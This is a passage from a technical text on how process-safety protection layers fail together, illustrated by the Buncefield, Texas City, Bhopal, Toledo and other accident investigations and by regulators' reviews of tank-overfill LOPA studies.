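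Records also miss some organisational failures. A technician who calibrates and tests an instrument with the same faulty reference gauge will record a pass, and a postponed test adds no failures to the record. Bridges and colleagues count every discovery of a failed layer as a near miss and expect 20 to 100 reports for each actual loss, but the industry reports about two. Because the records describe the past, a PFD averaged over the last ten years will barely move if a company cuts its maintenance budget this year, even though every layer may be getting worse at once.

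Measuring the effect of management directly would require comparing several kinds of layer across many sites to see whether sites with unreliable relief valves also have unreliable trips and slow alarm responses. The relief valve studies behind the CCPS guidance can't be used for this, because the published ranges don't show which relief valve and block valve figures came from the same site.

A single site can do a more modest study if its maintenance log records the date, technician and cause of each failed test. An engineer can then count how often one error reached two layers. For a pair of instruments calibrated in sequence, a weight of 0.17 means that about one error in 12 affects both. A site with 50 recorded calibration errors would expect about four that affected both, which is enough for a rough estimate. The engineer can then multiply the weight by the site's own calibration error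 rate to get the shared-cause probability. Estimating that probability directly from joint failures at the site would take centuries.

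## Accident investigations in which several layers failed together

A maintenance log can show that one error affected two layers, but staff usually correct the error before either layer is needed. An accident investigation starts from a demand that every layer failed to stop, and investigators examine the equipment, paperwork and staff accounts to find out why. In the accidents below, a shared gauge or pipe sometimes linked the layers, but more often the link was the people who ran or maintained them. In one case, it was little more than coincidence.

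### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and a disabled switch

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering unleaded petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire. At 3:05 the next morning the tank's gauge stuck, so the control-room screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. Petrol started to spill from the roof vents at about 5:37. The vapour cloud grew to about 360 metres across and exploded just after 6:00. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *The Buncefield Incident 11 December 2005* (2008) records 43 injuries, none serious, and the loss of 20 businesses' premises.

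The root causes come from the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*. The Competent Authority is the joint name for the two regulators of major-hazard sites in England and Wales, the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency. They could not publish this material until the criminal proceedings ended in 2010. On paper, the tank had several defences against an overfill:

- Supervisors could watch the level on the gauge display.
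- Three alarms should have sounded at successively higher levels. All three took their reading from the gauge, which had stuck below the lowest of them.
- A separate high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded another alarm. It could not operate because its test lever was in the wrong position.
- A red button on the screen appeared to close all the tank's valves. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this.

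The supervisors also had no independent way to check the gauge. Between the time it stuck and the overflow, 1,400 to 2,300 cubic metres of petrol entered a tank that held 6,000, depending on which of the night's two flow rates applied. Multiplying the flow rate by the time would have shown that the reading was wrong, but the supervisors had no flow readings for this pipeline. They could estimate the flow only from how fast the tank was filling, which they read from the same gauge. They also did not know that the flow had risen that night from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour.

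The high-level switch operated independently of the gauge. If the tank's floating lid rose far enough, it would lift a weight and trigger the shutdown. Technicians tested the switch by raising a lever by hand. The same model could also detect low levels, and was tested for that use by lowering the lever, but the lowered position disabled a high-level switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in its working position between tests, but the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not make this clear. The installer, Motherwell Control Systems, thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering and left it off. The switch could therefore pass a test and be unable to work minutes later, which the usual PFD formula does not account for.

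Motherwell also maintained the gauge, and the people responsible for the gauge and the switch, at Motherwell and at the depot, did not find or correct the faults in either. The evidence does not establish that the contractor was the common cause of both failures. The switch failed because its design invited a mistake and an instruction was missing, while nobody ever established why the gauge stuck.

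The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. They did not enter the failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened. By early April 2004 staff knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but the tank stayed in use for about three months before Motherwell fitted the new one. Another busy petrol tank was in use without a switch for at least nine months.

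The gauge stuck 14 times in 102 days, or about 50 times a year, which is 500 times the 0.1 a year that an analyst would conventionally enter in a LOPA for a control loop. Thirteen of these failures did no harm, because somebody noticed or because the tank was not close to full. If one sticking in 14 leads to a demand on the switch, there are between three and four demands a year, which is high demand mode. A switch with a PFD of 0.01 and an annual test would then allow an overfill about once in 70 years. One overfill is a poor basis for a rate, but it suggests that even a good switch would have allowed overfills far more often than the once in 10,000 years in the worked example, so the depot also needed to repair the gauge.

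Ordinary management problems lay behind both failures. Throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, partly because the depot took over the business of a neighbouring terminal in 2002. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes for 84 hours in a week. Head office gave them little engineering support. One supervisor had asked for a back-up switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. When the depot replaced the switches in 2004, nobody carried out the management-of-change review that its safety report required. The judge who sentenced the companies blamed "slackness, inefficiency and a more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety" more than cost-cutting.

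After the petrol escaped, the accident disabled much of the remaining protection. The firewater pump was meant to limit the harm, but a spark from it probably ignited the vapour and set off the explosion. The fire destroyed the sealant in the joints of several bunds, and fuel and firewater leaked out. A site-wide power loss stopped the pumps that could have removed the liquid. An analyst who asked whether each layer would survive the scenario could have predicted the damage to the joints, because the industry codes that the depot claimed to follow required fire-resistant joints.

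An analyst who checked independence would have refused credit for the three alarms in a scenario that starts with a gauge failure. The switch would have passed any check for shared parts. To find its fault, someone had to ask what the switch needed in order to work, then check on site whether the padlock was fitted. Regulators later reviewed how other British fuel sites had counted layers like the alarms.

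### Level readings that misled everyone at once

Nine months before Buncefield, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Operators restarting a unit after maintenance overfilled a distillation tower. Hydrocarbon liquid overflowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to receive emergency releases, and the drum discharged it into the open air. All the dead were in or near work trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum.

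The tower had three ways of showing a high level. Its level transmitter was set for the wrong liquid density and indicated a falling level as the tower filled. The sight glass, a window for reading the level directly, was too dirty to read. The redundant high-level alarm did not sound. The three devices were separate and had different faults, so a drawing would have shown no link between them.

The decision to start up linked the failures. In its preliminary findings, the CSB concluded that the level indicator, the level alarm and a control valve were already malfunctioning and that BP should not have started the unit. A PFD of 0.1 for the alarm would have been meaningless that day, because the alarm had already failed. The CSB blamed cost-cutting, production pressure and a failure to invest, a different diagnosis from the judge's at Buncefield, so more than one kind of poor management can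 evidently disable several layers.

The Caribbean Petroleum terminal in Puerto Rico, where a petrol tank overflowed and exploded on 23 October 2009, had fewer protection layers than it seemed to have. A float-and-tape gauge measured the level in the tank, and an electronic card should have sent the reading to the control room. The CSB found that the card on Tank 409 was out of service, so operators recorded the level by hand every hour. Early in its investigation, the CSB reported that the control-room staff did not know the tank was overflowing.

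The computer display and the hourly reading relied on the same float, although a worksheet could have listed them as two safeguards. For a scenario that begins with the gauge failing, neither would count, so the estimated overfill frequency would equal the gauge's failure frequency, conventionally 0.1 a year, or one overfill in ten years. Repairing the card would have let the control room see what the gauge was reading, but it would not have added an independent measurement. The CSB's *Caribbean Petroleum Tank Terminal Explosion and Multiple Tank Fires* (2015) lists the lack of redundant or independent safeguards against overfilling as a gap in regulation, which suggests that other terminals were also exposed.

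### Protective systems out of service together

The gas release at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. Water entered a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a volatile and highly toxic liquid, and started a runaway reaction. How the water got in is still disputed. The condition of the protective systems is much less so:

- The refrigeration system, which should have kept the tank cold and slowed any reaction, had been off for months.
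- The scrubber, which should have neutralised escaping gas with caustic soda, was on standby.
- The flare, which should have burned the gas, was disconnected while a corroded pipe awaited replacement.
- Water jets could not reach the top of the stack from which the gas escaped.

The first three systems used different equipment and physical principles. But the plant had stopped making methyl isocyanate several weeks earlier, and its managers treated protection as less urgent while the tank was still full.

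Whether outages coincide can matter more than how long they last. Suppose each of three systems is out of service for a tenth of the year, or about 36 days. If the outages are independent, all three systems are out together for about nine hours a year. If staff take all three out during the same shutdown, the systems are out together for the whole 36 days, although each has the same average availability as before. At Bhopal, restoring the scrubber and flare might not have been enough, because neither had the capacity for a release of that size.

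The July 2023 explosion at Dow's plant in Plaquemine, Louisiana, is closer to a true coincidence. The CSB's *Explosions, Fires, and Toxic Ethylene Oxide Release at Dow Louisiana Operations* describes the sequence. During maintenance that May and June, workers left portable lights inside a vessel called a reflux drum. The lights broke up after the restart, and metal debris punctured a rupture disc, a thin plate that should burst only under excess pressure. Ethylene oxide, which is highly flammable, then entered the relief pipe behind the disc. Staff had filled that pipe with nitrogen in 2020 to prevent ignition, but it had leaked out and air had replaced it.

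The ethylene oxide ignited, and the flame travelled about 50 feet to a relief valve. The valve correctly opened because the pressure had risen, and the flame passed through it into the reflux drum, which exploded.

Forgotten lights and a slow nitrogen leak have no obvious common cause. They coincided because nobody monitored the nitrogen. With weekly checks, they would have coincided only if the debris had punctured the disc within a few days of the leak. Without checks, the pipe could stay full of air for months or years until something else went wrong. A reviewer could have found this weakness by asking how anyone would know the nitrogen was still there, but not by comparing the two safeguards' parts.

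### Safeguards that relied on overloaded operators

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two operators, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. Liquid naphtha, a light fraction of crude oil, had overflowed from a tower into a drum that should have held only fuel gas. The two men opened valves and a flange to drain the drum to the ground, and the vapour ignited.

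The refinery's hazard studies had identified three types of safeguard against an overflow from the tower: relief valves, furnace trips, and alarms that relied on operators to respond. The CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) finds that the first two could not have prevented an overflow. The relief valves protected the tower against excess pressure, but liquid could leave through an open bypass pipe without passing through them. The furnace trips could act only after liquid had entered the fuel-gas pipes.

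A leak and an emergency shutdown that morning had upset several connected units. Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., the control console for those units recorded 3,712 alarms, or one every 12 seconds. Industry guidance treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood, because an operator cannot deal with them all, and the console averaged five times that rate.

The overflow developed quickly. At 5:41 p.m. an operator opened a valve to relieve a high level elsewhere, which sent naphtha to the tower. The naphtha filled the tower in about 14 minutes and the measured part of the drum in another seven. A high-level alarm for the drum sounded at 6:10, but the control room did not radio the outside operators until 6:17, after 55 roughly simultaneous demands on its attention. Somebody had temporarily silenced two high-level alarms on the tower. The most frequent alarm in the last hour was for high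 flow from the tower's unit to the drum, which indicated the source of the naphtha, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone acted on it. The valve stayed open until nearly 20 minutes after the fire.

The alarm records show the difference between an average failure probability and a conditional one. The console averaged about nine alarms an hour on 19 September and 254 on the day of the fire. A company that measured how well its operators answered alarms on ordinary days would learn little about how they would perform in a refinery-wide upset, the kind of event that sends liquid to the drum. The upset both created the demand and weakened the operators' response to it, so giving each alarm its own sensor would not have helped.

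The two level instruments on the Toledo drum show that diverse sensors can work as intended. One calculated the level from the weight of the liquid and was calibrated for a mixture of water and amine. Naphtha is much lighter, so this instrument read only about 67 per cent when the measured part of the drum was full. The other used radar, which does not depend on density, and it read correctly, but the operators did not have time to interpret its reading. At Texas City, the level transmitter also had the wrong density setting, and operators had no working second instrument.

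An automatic interlock could have closed the naphtha valve when the tower's level was high, but the 2016 design team may have deleted it. According to a comment in the project file, a generic LOPA required only a relief valve, and closing the naphtha valve through the BPCS was "good design, not IPL". The team had not considered an overflow into the fuel-gas drum, so it used a LOPA for one scenario to justify removing a safeguard that would have worked in another. No independence test can catch that error if nobody has written down the second scenario.

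After the fire, the refinery limited how far the naphtha valve can open. The maximum flow is now about 10,000 barrels a day, close to the 9,800 that the drum could drain through a closed system. More than 18,700 had been flowing before the fire. The limit does not rely on anyone answering an alarm. The refinery also began to track alarm floods daily as well as monthly, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*. Monthly averages can hide a bad day, and those for January and February 2022 had met BP's target.

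People's checks on one another's work can fail in the same way as alarms. The CSB's *Incident Reports* (2026) includes an accident at AdvanSix's plant in Chester, Virginia, in December 2021. An operator preparing a pump for maintenance locked and tagged its electrical switch and two isolation valves, but locked the outlet valve open instead of closed. Two days later a second operator issued the work permits, and two maintenance workers added their own locks to the box that held the keys. They saw the locks and tags on the valves but did not check the valves' positions. When one of the workers loosened the equipment, molten polymer sprayed out and caught fire, burning him severely.

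Three more people could have caught the first operator's error, but they all took the locks and tags as evidence that the job was done. In THERP's terms, the dependence was high or complete. A position indicator on the valve showed that it was open, and anyone who checked the indicator instead of the tag would have had independent evidence.

### A backup that drained through the same hole

The same CSB volume describes a November 2020 fire at Eastman's chemical plant in Kingsport, Tennessee, in which the link was physical. A gasifier, which turned coal into hydrogen and carbon monoxide, needed a constant flow of water to cool the hot gas and had two water supplies. When a corroded pipe support broke, it tore a hole in the piping, and most of the water from one supply escaped.

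The other supply should have been enough, but the check (one-way) valve meant to keep its water from reaching the hole had been stuck open for a long time. Eastman had never tested the valve. The second supply drained through the same hole as the first, and about a minute later hot gas burst two of the gasifier's four water pipes and ignited. Eastman's engineers had also believed that a loss of water would shut the gasifier down automatically on low level, but it did not.

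In this design, the two water supplies were independent only if the check valve between them worked. The probability of losing all the water after such a break has the same form as the THERP equation, with the probability that the valve is stuck open as the weight. If that probability is 0.1 and the backup supply fails from other causes with a probability of 0.01, the probability of losing all the water is about 0.11, so the backup reduces the risk by a factor of about nine instead of 100. If nobody ever tests the valve, it will eventually stick open, and the backup then gives no protection against this kind of break. An analyst who credits two supplies connected to the same pipe should therefore treat the valve between them as part of the backup layer and include it in the test programme.

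### LOPA tests that would have exposed the links

| Accident | Layers | What linked them | Test that would have exposed the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, 1984 | Refrigeration, scrubber, flare | Decisions to leave them out of service while the tank was full | Functionality in every operating mode; management of change |
| Texas City, 2005 | Level transmitter, redundant alarm, sight glass | Poor maintenance, and a start-up despite existing faults | Reliability; auditability |
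| Buncefield, 2005 | Three alarms | The gauge whose failure began the accident | Independence from the initiating event |
| Buncefield, 2005 | Gauge alarms and high-level switch | People who did not find or correct faults in either | Auditability; management of change |
| Caribbean Petroleum, 2009 | Control-room display, hourly readings | One float-and-tape gauge | Independence from the initiating event |
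| Eastman, 2020 | Two water supplies | Connected piping and an untested check valve | Independence, with the check valve inside the layer's boundary |
| AdvanSix, 2021 | Locks and tags, permit, workers' own checks | Everyone's trust in the first operator's work | Independence between people |
| Toledo, 2022 | Several alarms | One overloaded control room | Independence from the initiating event, including its effect on operators |
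| Toledo, 2022 | Relief valves, furnace trips | None needed, as neither could stop the overflow | Functionality |
| Dow, 2023 | Rupture disc, nitrogen in the relief pipe | Mostly coincidence, made likelier by a lack of monitoring | Auditability |

An analyst comparing drawings could have found the shared gauges and the connected water pipes. Finding the other links required asking about people, operating modes and tests, which takes longer. The table also makes the LOPA tests look more effective than they would be in practice, because it assumes that the analyst had thought of the right scenario and got honest answers.

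### Limits of accident evidence

The failure of every layer in an accident does not show that the layers depend on one another, because the accident could only happen if they all failed. Among 10,000 tanks like the one in the worked example, independent failures alone cause one overfill a year. If a shared cause disables both the alarm and the trip on 0.2 per cent of demands, there are 2.8 overfills a year. In either case, investigators will find that both layers failed in every overfill.

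The proportion of accidents with a shared cause is more informative. In the second case it is about 72 per cent, so overfills are about 3.5 times as frequent as they would be from separate failures alone. A study that applied a fixed definition of a shared cause to several hundred accidents could estimate this proportion for real plants. Its sample would have to include accidents without an interesting link, which are missing from a handful of well-known disasters chosen for their lessons.

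The CSB's selection of accidents is also narrow, because it investigates releases that cause a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. The 2026 volume covers 13 such events, and in many of them a safeguard was missing, rather than two failing together. At one plant an ammonia cylinder had no relief device, and at another a basement that filled with argon had no oxygen monitor. Dependence is only one way for protection to fail, but 13 events are too few to estimate its share of failures.

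Hindsight makes it easier to find links between failures, especially organisational links. An investigator who knows that a gauge and a switch both failed will look for a manager responsible for both, and there is nearly always one. The Competent Authority notes that poor shift handovers, a lack of engineers on site and missing management-of-change reviews preceded both Buncefield and a 1998 gas explosion at Longford in Australia. The resemblance is worth taking seriously, but measuring how much these conditions raise the risk would require also counting the sites that had them and did not have an explosion.

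Investigators may not know whether a layer worked. A company spokesman told EHS Today (*CSB on Refinery Blast*) that BP's interim report on Texas City assumed the redundant level alarms had not worked because its team was still trying to find out. The CSB based the probable causes in its 2026 volume on the companies' own investigations, and a company may prefer some explanations to others. Physical findings, such as a valve stuck open, are the most secure. Nobody can test the judgement that another safeguard would have prevented an accident.

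Plants could collect the missing counts themselves. At Toledo, an upset in November 2019 had sent naphtha from the same tower to the same drum, and operators closed the valve before the liquid reached the furnaces. The refinery investigated, but its long-term actions dealt only with ice-like deposits that had blocked another part of the unit. The operators therefore faced two demands in about three years and met one. That is too few demands to estimate a reliable PFD, but enough to question a value of 0.1. At Buncefield, the gauge had stuck 13 times before, and each time supervisors could have recorded what happened, who noticed and how long that took.

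## Regulators' reviews of submitted studies

After Buncefield, British fuel depots had until June 2007 to work out how reliable their overfill protection needed to be. A task group of regulators and companies had proposed LOPA as the common method. The Competent Authority then checked a sample of the results. According to a draft by UKOPA (2008), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, the check revealed fundamental errors.

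The 2009 review by Chambers and colleagues, at HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory, describes such errors in detail. HSE's inspectors supplied 15 LOPA studies of tank overfill as examples, and the reviewers closely examined seven, chosen to avoid repeating similar sites, so neither group is a random sample.

The reviewers accepted the companies' descriptions and had no other information about the sites. An unclear document could therefore have made two separate layers look shared. The reviewers could also have credited a layer that did not work, because documents alone would not have revealed a fault like the one at Buncefield, where the high-level switch was separate in the documentation but had been disabled on the tank.

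The 15 studies may also not all have been prepared separately. Nine of them give a PFD of 0.19 to at least one layer, and five of those nine give it to both their layers, which suggests a shared template or the same consultants. The reviewers report most of their findings on dependence as "many" or "several" instead of giving a count.

### Layers that shared a gauge, a controller or an operator

In 11 of the studies, the tank had one alarm from the gauge that operators used to control the level and another from a separate sensor set higher up. Both alarms relied on an operator to stop the transfer. The other four tanks had the gauge alarm and an automatic trip. Chambers and colleagues found that many studies failed to show that the two layers were independent, often because the same level device or controller appeared to serve both.

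Company B received petrol by rail and pipeline. Its second alarm had its own float switch, but the signal apparently passed through the same programmable controller as the gauge alarm. The study treated both alarms as independent protection layers, with PFDs of 0.079 and 0.0245. Its figures give 0.0000093 fatal explosions a year with both alarms and 0.00038, or 41 times as many, without the second. Meeting a target of one in a million would then require reducing the risk by a further factor of about 380 instead of 9.

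Removing all credit for the second alarm is pessimistic, because the shared controller would not always defeat it. The consultant used the larger factor anyway to specify a new trip, apparently because the trip would replace that alarm. But a company that wanted to keep its two alarms would have seen only the factor of 9.

Company E's two alarms had separate sensors, but the same control-room operator seemed to respond to both, so the reviewers would count only one alarm. The study gave the alarms probabilities of failure on demand of 0.1 and 0.085, so rejecting one raises the estimated overfill frequency by a factor of 10 or about 12, depending on which is rejected.

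Company C's study credited staff inconsistently. It gave no credit for monitoring a transfer, because the people monitoring it had also set it up. But it gave the same people's response to an alarm a PFD of 0.1, because an alarm offers a second chance to catch an error. An alarm does bring new information, but an operator who is tired or has misunderstood the job may still be tired or mistaken when it sounds. The alarm and trip also appeared to share a controller. The reviewers still thought the protection looked adequate, subject to checks on site, partly because a rail car holds too little fuel for a very large spill.

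Company G credited three layers: a manual shutdown from the control room (PFD 0.4), the gauge alarms (0.3) and a valve trip operated by float switches (0.42). Its initiating events were an operator failing to monitor the tank (0.05 a year), a level instrument failing (0.2), the gauging system failing (0.5) and an inlet valve failing (0.2). The reviewers could not see how Company G could credit the gauge alarms after the gauge had failed, and concluded that the layers shared too many components to be effective.

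If all three layers count in every scenario, Company G's tanks overflow 0.048 times a year, or once in 21 years. If the gauge alarms get no credit for the first three initiating events, the frequency is 0.136 a year, or once in seven years. If the manual shutdown also fails in those scenarios, because nobody knows the tank is nearly full, the frequency is 0.325 a year, or once in three years. Staff would remember overfills that frequent, so the site could have checked this result against its own history. The reviewers suspected that some of the failure rates were too high. They also objected to factors of 0.2 for staff training and 0.5 for fire alarms and emergency procedures, which together reduced the calculated final risk tenfold.

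Several studies used PFDs below 0.1 for alarms or trips not built to IEC 61511, which the standard does not allow. The lowest was 0.0063, a risk reduction factor of about 160, for a high-level alarm at an unnamed site. Similarly, Company E entered a gauge failure rate of 0.00037 a year for an initiating event, about 270 times lower than the standard's minimum of roughly 0.1. That figure probably covered only the radar sensor, and it was a PFD, although the calculation needed a frequency.

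### Company F's result without the dependent credit

Company F imported kerosene by pipeline. Its five initiating events add up to 0.231 a year:

- The gauge fails (0.1).
- The operator does not close the inlet valve (0.04).
- The inlet valve fails to close (0.011).
- Somebody lines up the wrong tank (0.04).
- Somebody miscalculates the free space in the tank (0.04).

The company credited one layer, which it described as the control system, alarms and operator action, with a PFD of 0.1. It then applied factors of 0.43 for the time spent filling, 0.03 for ignition, 0.1 for somebody being nearby and 0.5 for that person dying. The result was 0.000015 fatal fires a year, half the company's target of 0.00003, and the company recommended no further protection.

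The credited layer could not have worked after a gauge failure if its alarms read the same gauge. It also needed the operator to close the inlet valve, so it could not protect against that operator's failure to act or a valve that would not close. Removing the credit in those cases changes the result:

| Credit for the layer | Fatal fires per year | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Against all five initiating events | 0.000015 | 0.5 |
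| None after a gauge failure | 0.000073 | 2.4 |
| None after a gauge, operator or inlet valve failure | 0.00010 | 3.4 |
| As in the row above, with valve failures corrected to 1.3 a year | 0.00096 | 32 |

The last row also includes a unit correction. The company had entered 0.011 as a yearly frequency, but it is the probability that the valve fails to close on one occasion. Chambers and colleagues multiplied it by about 122 deliveries a year to get 1.3 failures a year. Elsewhere they assume 50 deliveries a year, which would put the result at 15 times the target.

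The gauge credit alone changes the result from a pass to a fail, although other choices matter more. The reviewers suggested that a target of one in a million, 30 times stricter than the company's target, might suit a single death better. They concluded that the tank might need a SIF of SIL 1 or higher. HSE staff told the reviewers that the company had since decided on SIL 2.

Company F sent only an annotated spreadsheet, so the table is based on the assumption that the company credited the layer against all five events. The values above come from the review's main text. Its appendix is unreliable because it lists a frequency 15 times higher with protection than without it.

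### Initiating events split into small probabilities

Some analysts applied the independence assumption before they reached any protection layer. They broke an initiating event into steps, gave each a small probability and multiplied. Company D did this for a ship arriving with too much petrol. There were four ship deliveries a year, and the steps were an error in the ship's documents (0.01), a failed third-party check (0.001), a tank operator who misses the rising level (0.75), a tank-side operator who misses it on the gauge (0.001) and a one-in-nine chance that the tank under study is the one affected:

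$$4 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 \times 0.75 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{-9} \text{ per year}$$

By the analyst's figures, a ship's excess petrol would threaten the tank once in 300 million years, even before the analyst credits any alarm. Chambers and colleagues point out that both operators and the first protection layer relied on the same gauge.

The tiny number had little effect on Company D's total, because lining up the wrong tank contributed 96 per cent of it. But the study also calculated the frequency of that event by multiplying probabilities, using 0.001 for the first operator's error and 0.01 for a second operator failing to notice it. With low dependence between the two in the THERP equation, the 0.01 becomes 0.06, and the frequency rises from once in about 540 years to once in 92 years. With high dependence, the 0.01 becomes 0.5, and the frequency rises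 to once in 11 years.

Splitting helps to explain why the studies disagreed so widely. Company A's ethanol tanks received 14 deliveries a year, and its study estimated a total of one initiating event in about 4,300 years. Company B's study estimated almost 12 initiating events a year for 192 deliveries. Per delivery, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 3,600. The reviewers thought that Company B might have been too cautious and that Company A's numbers were unrealistically low.

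### Recommendations that were better than the calculations

Despite these errors, 11 of the 15 studies recommended replacing the existing high-level alarm with an SIS or adding a new one, usually with automatic closure of the import valve. Chambers and colleagues call this "a good position to take" in light of the problems they found. Three studies concluded that the existing systems met the target. Company D's calculation indicated a need for only SIL 1, but its consultant recommended SIL 2, perhaps because of doubts about the data.

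An automatic trip with its own sensor and valve avoids most of the sharing found in these studies, because it needs neither the gauge nor the operator. But if a LOPA credits two dependent alarms with reducing risk by a factor of 100 when they reduce it by a factor of 10, the company will specify a trip that is ten times less reliable than the tank needs. Only one of the studies included a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result changes with an uncertain input. The reviewers did not check whether the companies had installed what their consultants recommended.

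### The guidance for petrol tanks

The Process Safety Leadership Group brought together trade associations, unions and the Competent Authority. It used the review's findings to write Appendix 2 of *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which applies LOPA to tank overflow. An annex lists the common failings, including crediting human tasks twice and not considering common-cause failures.

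The guidance requires every layer in the calculation to be effective, independent and auditable. IEC's annex applies its equivalent tests only to the layers it labels independent. Analysts can work at either of two levels of detail. In a simple LOPA, a layer gets no separate credit if it shares a sensor, operator or valve with another layer or with the initiating event. A more detailed LOPA needs only "sufficient" independence, but the analyst has to examine how each part can fail, typically with a fault tree and a human-reliability study.

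In *Limitations and misuse of LOPA*, Casey considers LOPA unsuitable wherever there are common causes. In practice the two positions are close, because the detailed option relies on a fault tree.

The guidance treats level control as one function that includes the gauge, the electronics, the operators and the valve or pump. The floor of about 0.1 failures a year applies to all of these together, so an analyst may not enter a lower figure for the sensor alone. Some gauging software warns of a stuck gauge or an unexpected change in level. These warnings do not count as a layer, because the same operator usually has to stop the transfer. They may support the reliability claimed for that operator, but the analyst should find out whether the operator has come to depend on them.

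Under the simple option, which bans shared parts, Company F could not have claimed credit for alarms against three of its five initiating events. The operator also needs time to notice an alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out. Under the guidance, the team should allow for new operators and for experienced ones who have never seen that alarm.

The simplest assumption is that an operator whose error started the scenario will not respond correctly to the alarm. A company needs a detailed analysis by someone competent in human reliability to claim credit for the operator's recovery from the error. This assumption is less strict than Bridges and colleagues' work-group rule because it does not automatically exclude a colleague on the same shift. If the gauge fails, the operator controlling the transfer may still earn credit for answering an alarm from a separate sensor.

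The guidance advises particular scepticism about one person checking another's work. The analyst has to explain why the checker would notice an error that the first person missed. Suppose an operator should open a valve and a colleague should confirm that it is open. If the operator forgets the task, the colleague may never be asked to check. If the operator opens the wrong valve and shows it to the colleague, the colleague may confirm that it is open without realising it is the wrong one. Operators may also take less care when they know that somebody will check. The guidance has four levels of dependence, from low to complete, but leaves the probabilities to a specialist. It gives no significant credit for informal checks.

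Besides relying on better calculations, the group set fully automatic overfill protection at SIL 1 as the benchmark for petrol tanks within its scope. A LOPA that gives two alarms too much credit is therefore no longer enough to justify doing without a trip, which protects a depot against some of its own analysts' mistakes.

### Studies submitted under the new guidance

The Competent Authority then asked for new studies from the 50 British sites with tanks in scope. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application*, report that dependence between initiating events and layers was again among the common problems the Authority's reviewers found. Some studies credited an alarm from the control system when the initiating event was a failure of that system, the same error as in Company F's and Company G's studies. Others listed an independent alarm without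 describing who would respond or how they would stop the flow.

One study described a second operator who checked the gauge reading by dipping the tank (measuring the level by hand). It gave each operator an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get a joint probability of 0.000001. The dip was a separate measurement, but Chambers and Pearson object that two people who work together at one site are likely to be dependent. They recommend THERP's dependence model, which gives a joint probability of 0.00005 at low dependence, about 50 times the study's figure, and 0.0005 at high dependence. At a depot with 50 transfers a year, the study's figure implies one undetected error in 20,000 years, and the high-dependence figure implies one in 40 years. HSE's human-factors specialists also regard 0.001 as very low for a single operator.

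When Chambers first looked at these sites' LOPAs in 2006, the support for the numbers was mostly an engineer citing a single source. Some later studies had better evidence, which Chambers and Pearson hope was a result of the guidance. They also warn that identical failure rates in several databases may not confirm each other, because one database may have copied the value from another.

The 2011 paper does not give the number of studies with each error, so it shows that the errors recurred but not whether they became rarer. It is also not a fully independent confirmation of the 2009 review, because Chambers led that review, co-wrote the paper and sat on the subcommittee that wrote the LOPA guidance.

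By 2020, Chambers reported that the fuel-storage sector and the wider process industries had widely accepted the guidance. In 20 years of reviewing LOPAs, he had also seen many studies that wrongly considered only one initiating event, taken from a single line of a HAZOP. This can hide a dependence, because an analyst who considers only the wrong-tank error never examines the scenario where the gauge and its alarm fail together. Chambers recommends adding up all the credible initiating events, of which a LOPA typically has three to five.

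In 2026, Bridges and colleagues still described LOPA studies crediting one work group or one SIF twice. Their account and Chambers's 2020 paper are based on professional experience, not on a new survey. To measure how common the errors are now, a regulator would have to draw a random sample of current studies, count the errors by a fixed definition and compare the documents with the equipment on site.

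## Audits and change records on how independence is kept or lost

A LOPA describes a plant at one point in time. Over the next ten years, staff will replace instruments, upgrade software and reorganise shifts, and any of these changes can connect two layers that the analyst correctly judged to be separate. Bridges and colleagues mention a similar but faster change, in which a welding permit was sound when issued because nothing flammable was present, but operating conditions then changed and flammable material reached the sparks.

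### Four changes that link separate layers

In each of these cases, every alarm and trip would still pass its next proof test.

A tank had two high-level alarms, one in the site's control system and one on a stand-alone panel. They had separate sensors, and different teams answered them. When the site replaces its control system, the project moves both alarms into the controller that runs the level loop. If each alarm has a PFD of 0.1, both previously failed in about one of every 100 loop failures. If 1 per cent of loop failures start in the new controller and disable both alarms, that probability doubles to about 0.02. If 10 per cent do, it rises to about 0.11, so the two alarms together are no better than one separate alarm was before.

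Staffing cuts can have a similar effect. Suppose one operator lines up the tanks for each transfer and another, on a different team, answers the alarms. With the 0.25 wrong-tank errors a year in Chambers's example and a PFD of 0.1 for the alarm, the demand rate on the trip is 0.025 a year. A manager then merges the two jobs. No drawing changes, but the person who chose the wrong tank now has to recognise the mistake when the alarm sounds. The demand rate rises to 0.14 a year at THERP's high level of dependence, or to 0.25 under the work-group rule, which gives the alarm no credit.

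In the third case, technicians replace the trip's worn-out level transmitter with a newer model that has a second output. Months later the control gauge becomes unreliable, and an engineer connects the spare output to the level loop. The trip works as before, but if the transmitter sticks at a low reading, it now both starts an overfill and disables the trip. If the transmitter causes half of the loop's 0.1 failures a year, and a separate alarm prevents nine in ten of the resulting overfills, the tank overfills 0.005 times a year, which is 50 times the estimate in the first worked example.

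Bypasses that last only a few hours can multiply the overfill frequency. Suppose a technician turns one key to disable both the alarm and the trip while calibrating them, and transfers continue during the work. The LOPA assumes that both layers fail together on one demand in 1,000, so nine hours of bypass a year would double the overfill frequency. Eight hours every month would make it about 12 times as high.

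### Changes inside and outside the modification clause

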